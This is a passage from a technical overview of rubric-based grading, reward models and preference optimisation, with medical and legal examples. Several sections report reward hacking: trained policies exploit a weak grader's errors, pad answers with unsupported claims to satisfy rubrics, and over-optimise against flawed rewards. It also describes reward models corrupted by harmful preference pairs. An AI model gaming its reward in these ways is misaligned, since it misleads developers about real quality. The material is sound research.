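GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas report its macro F1 score as 0.709, which averages performance on criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it does not. A grader that always gave credit would score only about 0.44. OpenAI took these measurements on just 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. It is less certain how well GPT-4.1 grades the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

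Two graders can agree with physicians equally well and still score the same model very differently. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B agreed with physicians at a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves. But when it replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader on HealthBench, one model's score rose by 6.9 points on the full benchmark and by 11.6 on the hardest questions, and fell by 6.4 on the widely shared criteria. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only when the grader is the same.

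A high score may also reflect thoroughness more than clinical judgement. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working without AI scored lower than OpenAI's models in the company's tests. This may be because a busy doctor's short reply would miss many criteria even if its advice was sound.

### Rubrics as Rewards: training on the criteria

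*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models, not only to test them. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer to each. These models also labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (an error to avoid). In one version, the labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria an answer met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

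One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The table shows how two invented answers measure up against the question's seven criteria. One calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. The other gives the safe dose and a one-line reason. A strict judge credits only criteria that an answer meets in full, while a lenient judge also credits those it half meets.

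| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge | Brief safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
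| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **0.32** | **0.51** | **0.49** |

With the lenient judge, the dangerous answer beats the safe one. Each criterion is reasonable on its own, but the weights let good arithmetic make up for a dangerous recommendation. Developers can avoid this by giving no reward to any answer that fails a safety criterion.

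Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall grade from 1 to 10, with no fixed weights. This improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's grades without criteria. They also trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
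|---|---|
| Judge's grade alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from expert knowledge in the reference answers, since a judge shown a reference answer did nearly as well as one given criteria written without that answer. An organisation that already has good model answers may not need its experts to write every criterion. The weights mattered less than expected, and in another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Using one fixed list of general criteria for all questions worked poorly.

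### Follow-up work in 2026

Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in training and in evaluation, so some of the measured gains could come from exploiting its mistakes. Another Scale AI team, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by comparing GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of both. In about a third of the cases where graders wrongly gave credit during training, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, as in the bicarbonate example.

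When Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the better grader, judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that did not see it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including information, so adding claims raised the score even when some were wrong.

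Other researchers have worked on the criteria and the graders. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges gave high marks for information that was missing from the answer, and got better results by adding explicit checks for this error. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated criteria built by consensus as more clinically relevant than those from a single generator, without knowing which were which. *RAR^2* (2026) reports over 95% agreement between its training signal and human experts on a sample of decisions. *RubricHub* (2026) found that criteria describing good features trained models better than a mix that included penalties, apparently because the grader was bad at recognising errors. This limitation is worrying for medicine and law, where avoiding certain errors may matter more than including every useful point.

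A rubric also cannot supply all the knowledge a grader lacks. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, LLM judges performed worse than human evaluators, mainly because they did not know the local clinical context. Rubric training may also improve presentation more readily than substance. In a small experiment on following complex instructions, *Autorubric* (2026) found the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

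Still, rubric training has helped specialised models outscore much more general models on medical benchmarks. The largest HuatuoGPT-3 model (27 billion parameters) scored 70.1 on HealthBench, compared with 55.5 for the model it started from and 57.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This comparison favours HuatuoGPT-3 because Chen and colleagues trained it with a grader that had learned from GPT-4.1's judgements, and GPT-4.1 also grades HealthBench answers.

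HealthBench Professional is a more independent test. It uses real conversations with clinicians, and at least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). It also uses a different grader and adjusts for answer length. HuatuoGPT-3 scored 71.4 on it, up from 33.3 before training and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 62.5, so the gains were not limited to one grader. On MedXpertQA, a difficult multiple-choice test of medical knowledge and reasoning, training raised HuatuoGPT-3's score only from 40.8% to 48.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 64.4%.

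## What reward models get wrong in specialised fields

A reward model may score text from a specialised field unreliably if it was trained on different material. Its scores may depend more on surface features, such as length, than on quality, and may reflect a single preference when users want different things. Faulty preference pairs from one field can also distort scores in others. These failures have different causes and remedies, and ordinary accuracy tests can miss all of them.

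### Scores that do not carry over to a new field

A reward model's accuracy can fall sharply even between two datasets on the same broad subject. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one public set of preference pairs and tested them on others, without using any data from the new sets. Three of the sets covered helpfulness and three covered harmlessness, and the researchers tested transfer only within each group. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3, picked the preferred answer in 79.3% of that set's test pairs but only 61.0% of those from another helpfulness set, Anthropic Helpful. When trained on Anthropic Helpful instead, the same model scored 72.6% on that set's test pairs, about 12 points higher.

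The study was mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the pairs that a larger one learns from. An organisation might try this if its experts could label only a few pairs. With labels from a 1-billion-parameter model, the large model scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50%. The change of dataset was usually a bigger problem than the weak labels. Across all the transfers, moving to a new dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points even with the original labels, and using the small model's labels lowered them by about one more point.

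Le and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy with a method called ANCHOR, which penalises large changes in the model's internal representation of each answer during training. It raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, but for a Qwen model moved between the same datasets, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.8%. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer lengths and labelling methods, so the study cannot show which difference caused the loss. The study also doesn't cover any profession, and a contract lawyer's standards probably differ from general helpfulness by more than these helpfulness datasets differ from each other.

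Benchmark scores can hide this weakness. The original RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, reused prompts from other benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original. Part of the drop comes from a harder format, in which a model usually must pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two.

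The average score also hides large differences between skills. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers and only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The score for precise instructions matters more to a firm whose documents must follow strict drafting rules.

The same model did less well on law. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to mainly Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments, and a person checked every pair. Skywork's model picked the better answer 70.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A sister model built on Qwen3-8B scored lower on RewardBench 2 but reached 78.1% on the legal pairs. Its better grasp of Chinese may explain part of the difference, but a Chinese law firm that chose between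 the two by their RewardBench 2 scores would still have picked the one that did worse on legal tasks.

Legal training does not necessarily make a model a good judge of legal answers. When Huang and colleagues prompted LegalOne-8B, a specialised legal model, to compare answers, it scored 74.7%, while the general model Qwen3-8B scored 75.7%. On drafting tasks, LegalOne-8B scored only 54.8%.

### Length and other surface features

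Law also provides an example of how length can mislead training. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built a different benchmark also called LegalRewardBench. They took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and put ten passages with each. One passage contained the answer in half the versions, and none did in the other half, where the right response was to decline to answer.

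Refusals tend to be short and unsupported answers long, so a reward model can learn to recognise length instead of checking the evidence. A common way of using a language model as a reward model makes this worse. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to an answer's tokens, so every extra token lowers the score. With natural logarithms, 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each total −13.9, while 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each total −21.1. The short answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely.

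Franzone and colleagues averaged the logarithms when testing on their own benchmark, which removes this effect from the test, but the training pairs still differed in length. They therefore rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the length of good answers while keeping the original faults. They then trained two models with DPO:

| Training data | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
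| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using retrieved passages | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped less than general ones, but balancing their lengths added about 20 points for Ministral. An organisation that sees little benefit from its own preference data should check it for patterns such as uneven length before buying more. An LLM judge labelled the pairs in this study and no lawyer checked the labels, so the scores show agreement with that judge more than with legal experts.

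Ministral also had a cruder bias towards "Yes". On yes-or-no questions about US housing law, the untrained model scored "Yes" higher almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions where the answer was yes and 0.3% of those where it was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2% respectively. On US bar exam questions, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could easily be due to chance in such a small test.

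A length bias can favour longer or shorter answers. In the data that Le and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but only 34% to 43% in the harmlessness datasets. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, preferred answers are on average a third longer than rejected ones, and nearly twice as long for tasks such as predicting sentences. A reward model that simply favoured longer answers might do fairly well on this benchmark, although longer answers may also contain better reasoning.

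Experts' choices can also train a reward model to favour well-presented answers. *MedArena* (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who compared two models' answers to their own questions. The clinicians explained their choices by citing depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy. The ranking of the models stayed stable after the researchers controlled for length and formatting, so length alone does not explain the choices. The clinicians may have mentioned accuracy less often because both answers seemed accurate. Still, a reward model trained on such choices could learn more about thoroughness than about safety, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on questions about medical images, judges accuracy separately from qualities such as relevance and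 comprehensiveness.

### One preference for people who want different things

Some differences in preference are legitimate, as with the two lawyers who disagreed about a liability clause. A good reward model should change its scores when the request changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 items, each with four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

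The best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs. It ranked the right answer first of four only 49.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning, the model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings in 58.0% of cases. So a lawyer who rephrased a request might get a different answer. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and real requests may state preferences more clearly or less clearly.

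Users often don't say in their request what they want from an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user with known criteria for a good answer. Each question has two answers, one that follows those criteria and one that deliberately avoids them. For meeting the user's criteria, human raters gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5, but both kinds scored at least 4.3 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

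No model chose correctly more than 76% of the time in any of the three subjects. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 72.4% to 75.9%. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. On questions about society, a 20-billion-parameter version of the reward model InternLM2 scored 67.1%, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.0%.

These scores are little guide to whether a model could adapt to a user, because the main test gave it no information about the user. They show how well a model can do by applying one general standard to everyone, and may overestimate even that, because the rejected answers were also slightly worse in general quality. When Ma and colleagues gave an LLM judge each user's criteria, its choices matched the human ratings for 97.5% of pairs, so the main obstacle was missing information. Adding users' past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy, but using a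 separate model to turn those questions into a list of criteria recovered the loss and often improved on the original score. A law firm could similarly give its reward model information about whether a memo is for a partner or a client.

A reward model can also impose a preference where none is justified. *RewardBench 2* includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues checked whether models scored every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers was larger than the gaps among the right ones. The model with the highest overall score on the benchmark scored 81.2% on this part. If a reward model consistently scores "red" above "green", training will make the policy say "red" more often. For an agency that wants twenty different slogans, these preferences could reduce variety without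 improving quality.

### Bad data in one field, harmful scores in others

A fault in a small set of specialised pairs can affect advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they first found it in language models that learned to write insecure code and then behaved badly elsewhere. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether it also happens in reward models. They further trained two Skywork reward models on 1,000 medical or 1,000 financial pairs, with the harmful answer labelled as chosen.

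The harmful answers sounded reasonable. In one pair, a 27-year-old with $11,000 of credit card debt and an employer that matches pension contributions asks what to do first. The harmful answer recommends delaying the pension because a month's interest is supposedly more than a year of the employer's contributions. The interest is actually about $200 a month, and the employer's contributions are worth several thousand dollars a year.

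Puri and Prakash then tested the models on 799 new pairs about eight subjects, written by a different language model. Before the extra training, neither reward model scored any harmful answer higher than the other answer in its pair. After training on financial pairs, the Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher in every legal pair and in 97% of medical pairs. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial pairs. Across the seven subjects outside the training data, this rate averaged 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training.

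They also trained the language models underlying these reward models on the same data, using only the harmful answers for SFT and the full pairs for DPO. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer across all eight subjects.

| Model and training method | Before training | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
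| Llama language model, DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama language model, SFT | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen language model, DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen language model, SFT | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

The comparison is imperfect because the language models have no score. The researchers instead counted how often these models gave the harmful answer the higher average log-probability per token. A model can rate a harmful answer higher by this measure without writing one. When asked open-ended questions, the models trained with SFT gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, and those trained with DPO gave none in 800 attempts.

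The vectors inside the reward models suggest why they are so easy to reverse. A reward model computes its score from a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the whole answer at its last token. In the original Llama reward model, the vectors for sound and harmful answers were 27.6 degrees apart. Training on the harmful pairs reduced this to 3.5 degrees, after which a shift of little more than a degree was enough to make harmful answers score higher. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the vectors were already much closer together, but the model scored harmful answers higher in at most about 8% of pairs.

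Training on a harmless preference had some of the same effects. As a control, Puri and Prakash used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was chosen. The vectors moved almost as close together, and the Llama model then scored the harmful answer higher in 22.2% of medical pairs and 9.5% of pairs overall. The polite answers were often vaguer, and the harmful answers in the test were often more reassuring, so the model may have learned to reward reassurance. A clinic that trained a reward model on its preferred bedside manner could accidentally teach it to favour harmful answers in the same way.

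Reversing all 1,000 labels is an extreme case. Ordinary datasets contain some bad labels, and the study does not show how many it takes to cause harm. The researchers also did not use the damaged reward models to train a policy. The damage barely showed on a standard test, *RewardBench 2*, where the two damaged Llama models lost only about five points and still scored higher than the undamaged Qwen model. Anyone who fine-tunes a reward model for one field should therefore also test it on harmful advice from other fields.

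### Why test accuracy need not predict the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs it ranks correctly, but reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce the answers that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model for legal memos ranks 95 of 100 test pairs correctly, but in the other five it gives very high scores to memos that cite invented cases. A policy trained with it may learn to invent cases in most of its memos, which would be a form of over-optimisation. A reward model with 85% accuracy and no such pattern in its mistakes could train a better policy.

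Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In Puri and Prakash's experiments, the average gap between sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 to about 3 even with the polite medical pairs. Unless developers rescale the scores or lower β, the KL penalty then counts for much more and the policy learns less from the reward. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on a policy's answers affect reinforcement learning.

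Test scores are much better at predicting how well a reward model selects answers than how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. The models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% produced similarly good policies.

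Some top-scoring reward models produced worse policies than reward models with much lower scores. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the two were trained on different kinds of prompts. A reward model may be less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a successful reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of downloading the finished model.

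In law, a reward model's accuracy also predicts how well it selects answers, but the benefits may be small. Huang and colleagues had ten reward models pick the best of four answers on two other legal benchmarks. The models' ranking on this task had a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on *LegalRewardBench*, but the best selector raised the average score only from 51.0 to 54.3. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 between its scores and the quality of policies trained with PPO. This was higher than for two earlier personalised tests, but it is based on only six reward models.

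### Larger judges, reasoning, rubrics and reference answers

A strong general model, prompted as an LLM judge, can outperform a trained reward model. On the legal pairs of Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.7%, while the best fine-tuned reward model scored 78.3%. Larger Qwen3 models also scored higher, from 75.7% with 8 billion parameters to 81.5% with 235 billion. Letting a model reason before it chose made less difference, ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.7 across five models.

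The researchers also asked judges to write a rubric for each question before comparing the answers, and separately gave them a reference answer:

| Judge | Question and answers only | With its own rubric | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.8% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
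| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 75.9% | 79.3% |

Judges hardly benefited from writing their own rubrics, and Kimi K2.5 did much worse with them. Huang and colleagues suggest that such rubrics stay generic, with criteria like clarity and completeness where a lawyer would name the legal issue. In the HealthBench experiments, criteria written without a reference answer also worked less well than those written with one.

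Every judge did better overall when given a reference answer. With that help, the small Qwen3 14B nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 working without it. The test favours this method, however, because the annotators had used the same reference answers to write the rubrics behind the labels. On drafting tasks, reference answers made GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 less accurate, perhaps because a good pleading can take many forms. Some of the remaining errors may also be due to noise in the labels, since annotators agreed on only about 80% of a small sample of pairs.

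Using larger judges has not solved the problem of differing preferences. In *RMGAP*, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters judged 69.8% of pairs correctly, matching the best small reward model. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts, the Qwen3 model kept the same order of answers only 16.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the small model. A large judge that is accurate on average could therefore give inconsistent signals during training.

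A large set of specialised pairs does not guarantee a better reward model. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 legal pairs, which GPT-5.2 had labelled with the help of reference answers. Trained as a conventional reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, Qwen3-8B scored 73.0%, less than the 75.7% it achieved with a prompt alone. Training it to write out a judgement raised the score to 79.0%, while giving the untrained model a reference answer raised it to 82.3%. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained nearly seven points from Bradley–Terry training, so the method can help a weak model. Comparisons by practising lawyers might also produce a better reward model than GPT-5.2's labels did. But an organisation that already has good model answers should try giving them to a general judge before it pays experts for thousands of comparisons.

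## How the model is optimised against the score, and what happens when it goes too far

Once a reward model can score answers, developers train the policy to give answers that score higher. Most methods try to raise the average reward while keeping the policy close to the reference model. But a reward model only approximates what experts want, so if training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

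### The objective and its best solution

For each prompt x, the policy π should make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the KL divergence is again the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a formula for the best possible policy, which earlier researchers had also derived:

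π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward / β). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy can do better, take the logarithm and solve for the reward:

r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves:

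β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and their rewards are 1.2 and 1.0. When β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the first probability by e¹² and the second by e¹⁰, so the first answer ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. Halving β squares this ratio.

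| β | Ratio of better to worse answer | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.2 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer only 55% of the time. A β of 1 would reproduce that split, but smaller values exaggerate it, which is one reason preference training makes outputs more alike. In the liability clause example, six in ten lawyers preferred Clause A. If the two clauses started out equally likely, a β of 0.1 would make the policy draft Clause A about 58 times as often as Clause B.

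The starting probabilities also matter. If the reference model gave the worse answer 20 times as often as the better one, training with a β of 0.1 would still leave the worse answer 2.7 times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and treats this as protection against mode collapse. The protection is weak, since an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear.

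Developers cannot apply the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so they use algorithms that approach the same solution.

| Method | What developers supply | Networks used in training | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Prompts and a reward | Policy, value model, reference model, usually a reward model | Yes |
| GRPO and GSPO | Prompts and a reward | Policy, sometimes a reference model, often a reward model or LLM judge | Yes, several per prompt |
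| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy and reference model | No |

### PPO, GRPO and GSPO: learning from new answers

PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, works in rounds:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. At each token, the software subtracts the KL penalty, β × log(π / π_ref), from the reward.
3. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect. The amount by which the actual reward exceeds this prediction is the advantage.
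4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each round. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and gives no credit for moving this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This clipping is separate from the KL penalty, which measures the total distance from the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that clipping limits increases in probability most for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to nearly 100%.

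The value model is often as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use one. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four drafts of a memo score 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2.01, 2, 2 and 1.99 would produce the same advantages as scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. With a noisy reward model, GRPO can therefore update the policy as strongly for a difference that is only noise as for a real one. Two openly documented recipes, *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), leave out this division.

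If every answer in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The recipe needs a lot of computation, however, because each round uses 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 in total.

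Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) clips whole answers instead of single tokens. If one token in a 100-token answer doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, that token has a ratio of 2 and GRPO clips it. GSPO uses the geometric average of the ratios over the whole answer, which is 1.007. Because these averages stay close to 1, GSPO sets a much narrower clipping range, and it clips every token of an answer whose average falls outside it. Alibaba's Qwen team introduced the method in 2025 because GRPO had been unstable in long training runs, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks for each token. GSPO clipped about a hundred times more tokens than GRPO, but the model still learned faster. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the gain comes from the clipping, since removing GSPO's other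 change, the weighting of each answer by its ratio, left the learning curves almost the same.

### DPO: learning from the pairs directly

DPO avoids the need for a separate reward model by using the earlier equation for the reward, r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards, and since both answers have the same prompt, the unknown term β log Z cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can calculate from the policy and the reference model:

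loss = −log σ(β × [log(π / π_ref) for the chosen answer − log(π / π_ref) for the rejected answer])

If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the difference in brackets is log 4, or 1.39. With a β of 0.1, the reward difference is only 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. A small β therefore lets training push the two answers' probabilities much further apart. Lambert notes that DPO fixes this trade-off in advance through β.

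DPO needs much less computation than PPO or GRPO. A set of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 answers, not many more than DAPO generates in one round, and the policy doesn't have to generate them. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. Thomson Reuters has used both DPO and GSPO for its legal model.

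A known fault of DPO is that it can lower the probability of both answers, because its loss depends only on their relative probabilities. Suppose each answer starts at 10%, and training lowers the chosen answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss improves because the chosen answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that no expert compared.

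These other answers can be the opposite of what the experts wanted. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo-1B to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, the share of unsafe requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probability of chosen answers also falls on pairs that were not in the training data.

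Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs whose answers have similar representations inside the model. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Organisations that train on expert edits probably face a higher risk, because a partner's corrected draft is usually very close to the original. However, measures based on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs in these experiments. A developer can at least track the probability of the chosen answers during training and stop if it drops sharply.

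### Why many recent recipes drop the KL penalty

The KL penalty requires a copy of the reference model, which takes up memory and computing time. Aryabhata 2's developers dropped the penalty because their two graphics processors could not hold both models. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's reasoning models, reports that under GRPO the policy moves far from the reference model even with the penalty, so keeping the copy was not worthwhile. DAPO's developers argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Olmo 3's developers reported neither over-optimisation nor instability after removing the penalty.

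These recipes rely mainly on verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics, where a high score usually means a correct answer. An organisation that uses a learned reward model has more reason to keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by field, and that mathematics often benefits from a weak penalty or none. Dropping the penalty can also weaken a model's other skills. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without it reasoned better about mathematical images but did worse on general benchmarks than a model trained with it. A law firm that trains a model to draft contracts without the penalty could likewise find that it gets worse at answering ordinary emails.

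The penalty can also keep training stable. In small experiments with rewards only at the end of a task, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO got worse during training without the penalty. The penalty in these experiments measured distance from a recent copy of the policy.

Some of the penalty's poor reputation may come from faulty implementations. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO applies it separately (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that GRPO's approach does not correctly optimise the objective. The training software accounts for how a policy update changes the penalty on a given answer, but not for how it changes which answers the policy gives. If the penalty is the simple log ratio, its average effect is then zero and it only adds noise.

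Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Applying the penalty correctly, by subtracting the log ratio from the reward, gave better results on mathematics and university-level science questions than the faulty versions did. DeepSeek corrected GRPO's version of the penalty for DeepSeek-V3.2. An organisation should therefore check how its training software applies the penalty before deciding that the penalty does not help.

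### Over-optimisation, as first measured in 2022

Over-optimisation means training a model so hard against an imperfect reward that the score rises while real quality falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained against such a reward model can raise its score by apologising more, without giving better answers.

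Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

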